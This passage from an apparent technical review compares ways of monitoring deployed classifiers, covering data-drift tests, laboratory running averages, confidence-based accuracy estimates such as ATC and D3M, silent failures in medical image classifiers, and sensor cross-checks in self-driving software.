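Even with 10,000 images, the detection rate for weak noise was not far above the 5% false-alarm rate that the threshold allows. Shifts that affect a smaller share of images are also harder to detect. From 1,000 images, the method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, a much smaller share than any in these experiments.

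Some of the detected shifts were harmless. The test raised an alarm on the official split of MNIST into training and test images, which should be alike. The researchers found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not make the classifier worse. In another collection, they trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested on photographs taken from the other. The test raised an alarm again, but accuracy did not suffer.

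All these samples were drawn at random from fixed collections. Successive camera images resemble each other, and Rabanser and colleagues left that harder case to later work.

### Alarms and real losses of quality

COVID-19 let researchers compare drift alarms with measured performance on real patients. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They ran a classifier for 14 findings and tracked its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. Their drift monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs.

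The AUROC hardly moved during the first wave, but the monitor raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and detected the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Each comparison used 500 images from periods of at least 30 days, which made some delay inevitable. Fewer patients came to hospital early in the pandemic, so the researchers had to lengthen some periods to find enough images.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift. To someone looking for a decline in quality, the same result could mean either that the alarm was false or that the performance figures missed a real decline. They could have missed one because a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and an average can hide a loss in a single finding. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averages changed by less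 than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

The monitor also detected some changes more easily than others. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% to trigger an alarm. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size again affected detection. The monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 it missed every increase they tried. The hospitals in the pneumonia example take 4,000 X-rays in less than ten hours, but a small clinic might need months.

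Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, approached the question of harm more directly by constructing shifts that could not affect the classifier's answers. Their two chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into 1,024 internal numbers, h, and then compute the outputs z with a simple formula:

z = W·h + b

Adding a change δ to h leaves the outputs the same if W·δ = 0. In these classifiers, h can move in 1,013 independent directions without changing the outputs. Badea and colleagues moved h in such a direction in six trials. A monitor that tracked a compressed version of h raised an alarm in all six, while one that tracked five of the outputs never did.

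The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The size of the change in the average output probability was a good guide to the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what was true. But when the researchers measured harm by how well the classifier ranked patients, it was a worse guide than a simple average of past losses. Whether an alarm signals harm therefore depends partly on which harm the hospital cares about.

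Both classifiers fell below the researchers' own quality threshold, but two better models gave the same result for the harmless shifts. The researchers also shifted the outputs of those two models directly, in six tests. The output monitor detected the four larger shifts, while the monitor of internal numbers detected none. Watching more of a system's internal data is therefore not always safer than watching its answers.

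A test can also miss a harmful shift because it analyses the data in the wrong way. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Testing one variable at a time missed a subtle change in age, even though the model's false positive rate rose. They recommend running several kinds of monitor and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This should miss fewer declines, but each monitor adds its own false alarms.

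### Running averages in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have used a version of this method for decades. An analyser that measures sodium or creatinine in blood can drift and still report plausible numbers. Staff check it at intervals with control samples whose values they know, but *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* points out that a laboratory can release hundreds of patients' results between two checks. Patient-based quality control monitors the analyser between checks by tracking the average of patients' results. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "average of normals" that Hoffmann and Waid proposed in 1965.

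One common formula updates the average with every new result x:

new average = λ · x + (1 − λ) · old average

With λ = 0.1, each new result makes up a tenth of the updated average. If the analyser suddenly starts reading too high, the average is expected to move 65% of the way to its new level after 10 patients and 88% after 20. An alarm sounds when the average leaves a fixed range.

Lukić and Ignjatović (2021) tested this approach in a small laboratory in Belgrade, in *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*. They added artificial errors to past results and measured the hollow period by counting the patients before each alarm. For sodium, an error of +4% took a median of 7 results to detect. For creatinine, an error of +15% took a median of 86 results and as many as 360, which is about three and a half days of work.

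They then ran the method for six months on 73,059 real results for ten substances and got 17 alarms. About 11 came from the patients or their samples. For example, one patient had a history of extremely high cholesterol, and one blood sample had been diluted with saline. They found no cause for four of the alarms.

Only two came from the analyser, both for sodium. In each case the control results had shifted by about half a standard deviation but were still within their limits, so the usual check would have passed the machine. Staff recalibrated it and remeasured that day's samples. No patient's result had been wrong by more than the permitted error, so both times the running average gave a warning before the drift became serious.

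Large hospitals have a different problem because their patients vary so much. Kidney patients have high creatinine, and mixing their results with everyone else's widens the normal range of the average, which can hide a small drift. Wei and colleagues studied 384,730 creatinine results from three identical analysers in a Beijing hospital. They left out departments with unusually high results and monitored the ratio between the running averages of two machines. For a simulated error of 5.28 µmol/L, the share of affected results that triggered an alarm rose from 7% with the traditional method to 16% with the selected departments alone, and to 29% when the ratio was added. Together, the two changes reduced the median number of patients before detection from 34 to 20.

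The more sensitive method also gave more false positives. The simulated error affected only one machine, but all three used the same batches of reagents. If a bad batch shifted two machines equally, their ratio would stay close to 1.

This view suits laboratories because the error they worry about most, a constant bias, directly shifts the average result. But a classifier can produce more false positives and more false negatives and still give the same number of positive results.

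### Loans, fraud and changes that leave no trace

Solozobov's study of credit decisions shows how monitoring works when conditions keep changing. He trained a simple model on 2008 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, and then monitored it on loans from 2009 to 2018. The full dataset has about 1.37 million loans. He used four measures: the PSI of the borrowers' data, the PSI of the model's scores, how undecided the predictions were, and a KS test on the model's confidence.

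The combined alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there until 2018, although he had not yet altered any data. Borrowers and lending standards did change over those years, and the yearly default rate rose from 13% to as much as 27%. But his evaluation measures do not include the model's accuracy, so they can't show whether the alarms were justified.

Solozobov then added noise to the borrowers' income and debt figures. From 2012 onward, this made no difference to the combined alarm, which was already at its maximum. The noise did change the underlying numbers, for instance raising the PSI of the model's scores for 2013 from 1.03 to 1.21, but a lender would have only one version of the year's data and could not make that comparison. He describes the fixed reference from 2008 as a stress test, since lenders normally update their models. Updating the reference sample would also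 quieten the alarm, but a slow decline can go undetected if the reference changes with the data.

In another trial, he left the borrowers' data unchanged but flipped up to 25% of the labels, swapping "repaid" and "default". None of the four measures changed. The monitors never receive labels, so this result follows from how he built them. It confirms that the blind spot exists, but does not show how often it hides real declines.

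The companion paper repeats the experiment on 590,540 online payments over 182 days. The payment data were much more stable, but the monitors had the same blind spot. This blind spot may matter a great deal for fraud, because criminals try to make their payments look like those of honest customers. If they succeed, the data look the same while more of the payments are fraudulent.

### Inspection instead of a verdict

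The main objection to watching the data is that many shifts are harmless and some declines leave the data unchanged. The first point is well supported. The image experiments included harmless shifts, and Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

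Supporters reply that an alarm should start an inspection. Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital should pay experts to label recent cases when a drift alarm sounds, which avoids the cost of constant labelling. Rabanser and colleagues propose that experts label the cases most typical of the new data, so that developers can check the system against them. In their experiments, labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred cases gave a good estimate of accuracy.

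A drift alarm can also show that a hospital is checking the wrong cases. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match its mix of patients. It measures an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2% if it keeps labelling 90 men and 10 women. Kore and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change its sample.

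Inspections are practical only if alarms are fairly rare. The Belgrade laboratory had an alarm about every 11 days across ten kinds of test, and staff had a fixed routine: look at the patients' results, retest three samples from the day before, run the control samples and read the maintenance log. An alarm that stays critical for eight years, like the one for the Lending Club loans, doesn't indicate when to inspect.

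Inspection also depends on people, and there is little evidence about how well it works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. It found that software does much of the watching, but people still do much of the setting up of monitors, investigating of alarms and responding to them. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use.

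The reply also does not answer the second half of the objection, because a decline that does not change the data triggers no alarm and therefore no inspection. After a change in the definition of pneumonia, for example, the hospital would discover the new errors only if it checked some answers for another reason.

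## Second view: let the model estimate its own accuracy

A change in the data matters to a hospital only if its classifier starts to make more mistakes. Supporters of the second view try to estimate the number of mistakes directly. They use two signals that are available for every case, even without labels: the classifier's confidence in its answer, and whether slightly different versions of the classifier that fit the training data about equally well would answer differently.

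A classifier tends to be less confident about blurred or ambiguous X-rays, and it also makes more mistakes on them, so its confidence scores carry information about its accuracy. If the hospitals buy new machines and the scores stay as high as before, the change was probably harmless. If many more scores fall close to 50%, accuracy has probably dropped, and the size of the shift suggests by how much. A drift alarm alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

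### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, then average confidence equals accuracy. Zafar and colleagues use a confidence-based estimate as one of their monitors. They note that it needs well-calibrated probabilities and a large enough sample, and that it can't show which groups of people a decline affects. Neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

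Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that can work even when the probabilities are too high or too low. They call it average thresholded confidence (ATC), and it has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled cases from familiar data.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those cases exceeds.
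3. Count the share of new, unlabelled cases above that threshold. This share is the accuracy estimate.

Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled X-rays right. The hospital sorts them by the classifier's confidence and sets the threshold so that 900 score above it, say at 0.72. If only 780 of 1,000 new X-rays score above 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 78%, and the hospital should expect about 220 errors instead of 100.

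The estimate is good as long as the number of X-rays above the threshold that the classifier gets wrong is about the same as the number below it that it gets right. Among the 1,000 labelled cases, for example, 40 confident errors above the threshold might cancel out 40 hesitant but correct answers below it. Suppose that 80 of the 780 new cases above the threshold are wrong and 60 of the 220 below it are right. The true accuracy is then 76%, close to the estimate of 78%. If 200 of the 780 are wrong and the same 60 are right, the true accuracy is 64%, but the estimate is still 78%.

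Garg and colleagues tested ATC on photographs, satellite images, product reviews and other data. One variant uses the spread of probabilities across all classes instead of only the highest probability. On average, its estimate differed from the true accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on a new collection of ImageNet photographs and by 1.6 points on Amazon reviews. For most other ordinary shifts, the gap was between 2 and 5 points. The estimate is precise enough to reveal a collapse, but an error of this size could easily hide the December decline in the pneumonia example, which was only 3 points.

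The gap was much larger when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of things, such as a known type of animal but a species missing from the training data. In four such tests, the gap was between 12 and 19 points.

Whether ATC would detect the drop in accuracy during the pneumonia outbreak depends on which patients the classifier is unsure about. Suppose the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold on 80% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 99% of the others. When pneumonia rises from 5% to 21% of patients, ATC's estimate, which is the share of X-rays above the threshold, falls from 98% to 95%, as does the true accuracy. But if 98% of X-rays in both groups exceed the threshold, the estimate stays at 98% while the true accuracy still falls to 95%.

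Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which a classifier relies on one reliable clue and one unreliable clue. For example, an X-ray classifier might use the appearance of the lungs and a mark that one hospital prints on images of its sickest patients. If the mark becomes a worse guide to illness, accuracy falls and ATC estimates the new accuracy correctly. If the signs in the lungs also become fainter, ATC can overestimate accuracy. No method of this kind works for every shift, so a hospital has to judge which shifts are likely.

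### Disagreement among plausible versions of a model

A classifier learns one rule from its training data, but many slightly different rules would have fitted those data about as well. These rules mostly give the same answers on familiar X-rays. If they disagree more often on new X-rays, the training data no longer determine what the answer should be, and the classifier's own answer is less reliable.

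Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor on this idea, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with a special last layer that gives a range of possible scores for each case. The classifier's normal answer comes from the average over this range.
2. Take a batch of familiar cases, without labels, and draw many alternative sets of answers from the range. Record the largest share of cases on which any one set differs from the normal answers. Repeat this for many batches.
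3. Do the same for a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the largest disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the familiar batches.

For a batch of m cases, the quantity to monitor is:

disagreement = max over k of (number of cases where set k differs from the normal answers) / m

Suppose each batch contains 50 X-rays, and in 95% of familiar batches the largest disagreement is 6 X-rays or fewer. A new batch with 9 disagreements would trigger an alarm, but one with 5 would not, even if its images came from a new machine and looked quite different.

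Once the familiar batches are on record, D3M does not need the training data, which is useful if privacy rules restrict the storage of patient records. It also avoids retraining during monitoring. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs both the training data and retraining.

D3M's measure of disagreement depends on the classifier's confidence. Because only the last layer varies, the alternative sets of answers tend to be too similar. Nguyen and colleagues make them more diverse by flattening the probabilities and drawing answers from them at random. If the classifier is extremely confident in a wrong answer, most of the draws will still repeat it, and the disagreement will stay low.

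#### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two classes. They assume that the correct answer for any given input has not changed, so the guarantees don't cover a new definition of pneumonia. With enough training data, the false alarm rate under a harmless shift stays close to the level the user chose, whatever the batch size. Under a harmful shift, larger batches make detection more likely, and detecting a more harmful shift takes fewer cases.

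If the classifier was poor to begin with, plausible alternatives may disagree with it as much on familiar data as on new data. The detection rate is then about as low as the false alarm rate, and collecting more cases does not help. A more accurate classifier makes this less likely.

In these proofs, "harmful" means that some plausible alternative disagrees more on the new data, which is not quite the same as lower accuracy. If accuracy falls, disagreement must rise for at least one alternative, the correct rule. To prove the reverse, the paper requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the shift changes the probability of any set of inputs, and ε is a margin for error. But the inputs on which two rules disagree are one such set, so their probability cannot rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore never hold when the data have shifted,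 and the proof does not establish that an alarm means lost accuracy. The evidence for D3M on this point comes from experiments.

#### Benchmarks and hospital records

The table gives detection rates for three shifts that lower accuracy, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. The last column gives the rates for a test on the distribution of the classifier's outputs, set up as in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of drift tests.

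| Shift | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | Test on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs, new collection | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tumour slides, other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

Both disagreement methods did much better than the test on outputs, especially with only 10 cases, but D3M's results varied widely between training runs. For heart disease with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 points, and the average rate with 20 cases (25%) was lower than with 10. The figures also include only runs that kept the false alarm rate on familiar data below 10%, so a hospital would have to tune the settings carefully before relying on them.

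Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on GEMINI, a collection of hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly changed and D3M gave few alarms, while several measures of the distance between old and new data gave many. This supports the main claim of the second view, that a monitor can ignore changes in the data that don't harm the model's performance.

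In another test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added increasing proportions of patients over 85. Performance dropped, and D3M detected the decline more often as the proportion grew. The other methods detected it too, and D3M's advantage on these records was fewer false alarms. The age gap was so large that the decline may have been unusually easy to detect.

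D3M does not yet work for models that classify by following instructions in a prompt, which is the usual way of using a language model. But it can monitor a text classifier built on top of a language model.

### A second model that predicts errors

Another approach is to train a separate model, an error estimator, to predict from each input how wrong the main model's answer will be. Predicting errors can be easier than correcting them, because errors often concentrate in recognisable groups. In one experiment in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier did badly on photographs of men with blond hair. To predict those errors, an error estimator only has to recognise such photographs.

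The method also works with a quite inaccurate estimator, because the estimator only has to rank most cases roughly from low to high error. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose a threshold for the true error and another for the predicted error. They choose the pair that catches the largest share of cases with high true error while keeping false alarms below 20% of flagged cases.

The monitor then counts flagged cases as they arrive. In the more sensitive of their two tests, it raises an alarm when:

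share flagged so far − share falsely flagged in the labelled data − margin > share correctly flagged in the labelled data + margin

Suppose the estimator correctly flags 7% of the labelled cases and falsely flags another 1.5%. After some weeks, it has flagged 14% of new cases. Subtracting 1.5 points for false flags and 2 points for chance leaves 10.5%. This is above 8%, the original 7% plus a margin of 1 point, so the alarm sounds.

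The margins account for the monitor checking after every case, so the total probability of a false alarm stays below a fixed limit however long the monitoring continues. The daily drift tests in the pneumonia example have no such limit.

This guarantee requires that the share of false flags does not rise on new data. Suppose the classifier used to make mistakes on low-contrast images, and a new machine produces low-contrast images that the classifier handles well. The estimator would flag them anyway and cause a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly.

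They first tested the method on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed most of a subgroup from the training data and gradually brought it back during monitoring. The error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

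A test on US census data was harder. For each state, the researchers trained a model on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then applied it to data from the other states for 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

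### Whether low confidence picks out the wrong answers

All these methods look for a decline across many cases. A doctor who works with a classifier also needs to know which individual answers to doubt. Identifying those answers is a stricter test of the classifier's confidence, because a confident error can no longer cancel out a correct answer given with low confidence.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to six collections of images. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) repeats it on chest X-rays, skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. That paper uses "silent failure" to mean a wrong answer with a high confidence score, which is narrower than the term's meaning in software engineering.

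Both studies remove answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and average the error rates of the answers that remain at each step. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 cases right. If its two errors are also its two least confident answers, the AURC is 3%. If they are its two most confident answers, the AURC is 49%, although accuracy is 80% in both cases.

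The researchers compared plain confidence with several more elaborate scores. ConfidNet adds a component to the classifier that learns to estimate the probability of the correct class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and a method by DeVries and Taylor learns a confidence score during training. Dropout averaging, a simpler method, runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the resulting probabilities.

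The table gives the AURC, in per cent, for some of the medical tests.

| Images | Plain confidence | Dropout averaging | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
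| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

Across all 13 medical tests, the three trained scores beat plain confidence in 14 of 39 comparisons. Dropout averaging did better, beating plain confidence in eight tests, tying in four and losing in one. Jaeger and colleagues found similar results for one type of network. In their 12 tests that did not introduce new classes, dropout averaging beat plain confidence 11 times, ConfidNet five times, and the other two trained scores less often.

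Even dropout averaging sometimes made results worse. With a different type of network, it raised the AURC for tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital from 6% to 30%. The medical study also found that the same score could help under one version of a shift and do harm under another. On chest X-rays, for instance, dropout averaging improved results when the researchers brightened the images but worsened them when they darkened the images. A hospital therefore can't rely on a score's average result to predict whether it will work after the next change.

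The skin lesions are the most worrying case. The AURC was about 0.5% on familiar types, but close to 50% on new types for every score. In the examples that Bungert and colleagues inspected, the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data, so their appearance gave the classifier no basis for lower confidence. The researchers concluded that the systems they tested were not reliable enough for clinical use, because three of the four tasks had substantial rates of silent failure. Their results apply to image classifiers of that time.

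Jaeger and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers commonly calculate plain confidence. With the usual 32-bit numbers, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the software cannot rank the most confident answers. In one test, this affected 82% of cases. The probability that a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one was 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. Some earlier comparisons may therefore have made plain confidence look worse than it is.

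### Confident errors

The main objection to this view is that a model can be confident when it is wrong, as the skin lesions illustrate. Supporters reply that recalibration and disagreement can recover part of the missing information.

A common form of recalibration is temperature scaling. It divides the classifier's scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the confidence is:

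confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the scores differ by 4, a temperature of 1 gives 98% confidence and a temperature of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the temperature using labelled, familiar data so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible.

Garg and colleagues measured how much this helps when average confidence is the accuracy estimate. They also tested a simple form of disagreement, training two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings and using the share of new cases on which the copies disagreed to estimate the error rate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

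| New data | Average confidence | After recalibration | Disagreement of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, new collection | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes, corrupted | 32.4 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Digits from other collections | 21.2 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 35.7 | 26.1 | 23.5 |

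Across the study's 20 combinations of dataset and shift, recalibration cut the mean gap from 24.6 points to 13.5 and disagreement cut it to 13.1, each a reduction of a little under half. Recalibration helped in all 20 combinations, but disagreement was sometimes much better than uncorrected confidence and sometimes worse. The remaining gap is large enough to hide a serious decline, particularly when the new data contain unfamiliar kinds of things.

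ATC usually came closer than either, and recalibration often improved it further. Recalibration cut ATC's gap from 2.1 points to 0.8 on the new ImageNet collection, but widened it from 2.6 to 4.9 on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

Recalibration would not improve ATC for the pneumonia classifier. With only two classes, temperature scaling changes every confidence score but not their order, so the same X-rays stay above the threshold. A doctor who reviews the least confident answers would still review the same patients.

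Estimating accuracy from disagreement can fail when two copies of a model make the same mistake on the same patient, because their agreement makes the estimate too high. This can happen when both copies were trained on the same data and learned the same misleading pattern, such as the link between irregular shapes and malignant lesions. A system built separately, from other data or with another kind of sensor, may be less likely to share the mistake.

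## Third view: compare the system with an independent observer

Supporters of the third view, many of them safety engineers, want to compare a system with an observer that gets its answers in a different way. The observer can be another sensor, another model, a person, or a physical rule, such as a limit on how far a pedestrian can move in a tenth of a second.

The safety engineer argues that a declining system gives poor evidence of its own condition, because the fault that spoils its answers often spoils its confidence scores too. Comparing the system with an independent observer also needs no labels. If the two contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a drift alarm can go off when there is no error.

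Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) apply this idea to self-driving cars in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*. A car can work out its position and movement from satellite signals, laser scans, camera images and measurements of its own acceleration. Tall buildings can make the satellite position unreliable, and crowded scenes can mislead the camera method, but neither affects the acceleration sensor. The researchers argue that engineers miss the chance to compare components if they only monitor each one separately.

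### Residuals and their blind spot

A residual is the gap between a sensor's reading and the best joint estimate from all the sensors. Suppose three equally precise sensors measure the distance to a car 20 m ahead. The best joint estimate is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which here is the average of the readings.

| Readings (m) | Joint estimate (m) | Residuals (m) | Natural conclusion |
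|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 20, 20 | 21 | 2, −1, −1 | the first sensor is wrong (true) |
| 23, 23, 20 | 22 | 1, 1, −2 | the third sensor is wrong (false) |
| 23, 23, 23 | 23 | 0, 0, 0 | nothing is wrong (false) |

In the first row, the check works, although the faulty sensor still shifts the estimate 1 m from the true distance. In the second, two faulty sensors outvote the good one. In the third, all three sensors have the same error, so the residuals are zero, as they would be if the car were actually 23 m away.

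Real sensors never agree exactly, so engineers allow for noise. A common test divides the sum of the squared residuals by the noise variance. In the first row the sum is 6. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the result is 24, far above 5.99, which noise alone would exceed 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 m, the result is only 1.5, and the test misses the 3 m fault.

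The blind spot in the third row exists for any number of sensors and unknown quantities. Let x be the unknown quantities and H a matrix that converts them into the readings that perfect sensors would give. The actual readings are:

z = H·x + error

If x̂ is the least-squares estimate, the residuals are z − H·x̂. Now add a further error of the form H·c to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would change if the unknown quantities really had changed by c, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c and the residuals are:

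(z + H·c) − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

They are the same as before. In the distance example, H is a column of three ones and c is 3 m.

Much of the work on this blind spot concerns electricity grids. Operators estimate the voltages across a grid from more measurements than they need, and use the residuals to find bad measurements. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) and *A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) both use this derivation to show how an attacker who controls the right meters could shift the estimate without changing the residuals. The derivation is for linear equations, but those for alternating current are nonlinear. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) constructed false readings that fit the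 nonlinear equations too, and concluded that grids need defences besides consistency checks.

An attacker has to choose the errors carefully, and separate faults seldom produce errors that match like this by accident. But a single cause can easily produce matching errors. If a technician calibrates all three distance sensors against a target that is 20 m away but marked as 23 m, all three will read 3 m too high at that distance.

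Checking readings against earlier ones has a similar weakness. If two cars have been driving at the same speed, the gap between them can't jump from 20 m to 23 m in a tenth of a second, so a sudden fault is easy to detect when it begins. But a sensor that drifts by 1 cm a second reaches the same error in five minutes without an implausible jump.

### How many faulty parts the checks can identify

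A failed comparison shows that something is wrong, but an engineer also wants to know which part to distrust. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone borrow a method for this from research on computers with many processors. In the original model, by Preparata, Metze and Chien, processors do the same computation and check one another's results. Checks by a working processor are always correct, while a faulty one may pass or fail any processor it checks.

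A system is t-diagnosable if the results of the checks always identify every faulty part, provided that there are no more than t of them. A system with n parts is t-diagnosable if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It has at least 2t + 1 parts, so the working parts are in the majority.
2. At least t other parts check each part.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p parts checks more than p parts outside the group.

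Antonante and colleagues illustrate this with five parts in a ring, each checking only the next. The first condition would allow two faults, but the second allows only one, because each part has only one checker. If part 5's check of part 1 and part 2's check of part 3 both fail, and the other checks pass, two different pairs of faulty parts would explain the results equally well.

| Check | Result | If 1 and 3 are faulty | If 1 and 2 are faulty |
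|---|---|---|---|
| 1 checks 2 | pass | unreliable, happens to be right | unreliable, wrong |
| 2 checks 3 | fail | right | unreliable, wrong |
| 3 checks 4 | pass | unreliable, happens to be right | right |
| 4 checks 5 | pass | right | right |
| 5 checks 1 | fail | right | right |

If all five parts checked one another, the results would identify any two faults. With seven parts, they would identify any three. Adding parts and checks therefore helps only while most of the parts work. The theorem depends only on the number of faults, not on how likely they are to occur together, and dense fog could impair most of a car's sensors at once.

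### Tests in a driving simulator

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tested cross-checks on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has three modules that detect obstacles, one each for camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a fourth that combines their results. The researchers compared all six pairs of modules in three ways, which makes 18 checks. A check fails if the two modules report different numbers of obstacles in the area both cover, place the same obstacle at least 2.5 m apart, or assign it to different classes.

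The more reliable these checks are, the more simultaneous faults they are guaranteed to identify. If a check always fails when either module has the fault, the guarantee covers up to five simultaneous faults. If a check may pass when both modules have the fault, as with two image classifiers trained on similar data, the guarantee covers up to three. If a check may pass whenever there is any fault, there is no guarantee.

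The software was tested in ten simulated scenes, such as an overturned truck in the lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, at different times of day and in different weather. The simulator supplied the true positions of all obstacles. The table shows how accurately four methods interpreted the checks on 165 test snapshots.

| Method | Is anything wrong? | Which parts are wrong? |
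|---|---|---|
| Suspect everything that a failed check covers | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Suspect the less reliable module in a failed check | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| Find the fewest faults that explain the failed checks | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Estimate the most probable faults | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The middle column matters most for detecting a decline, and no method did better there than the simple rules. The probabilistic method sometimes treats a failed check as a false alarm. Its low score comes mainly from judging whether the modules were at fault. It scored 88.5% when it judged only their outputs.

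The last column makes identification look easier than it was, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment and a method can be right most of the time by reporting them absent. Antonante and colleagues report that the probabilistic method found about 67% of the faults that were present, and that about 85% of the faults it reported were real. Adding comparisons between successive snapshots made little difference to its overall accuracy.

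In another scene that was not in the training data, a deer crossed the road. At first, no module detected it and the monitor gave no alarm. The radar then detected the deer while the camera still missed it, and this disagreement triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor had no control over the brakes, so the warning did not prevent the collision. In ten repeats with different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms.

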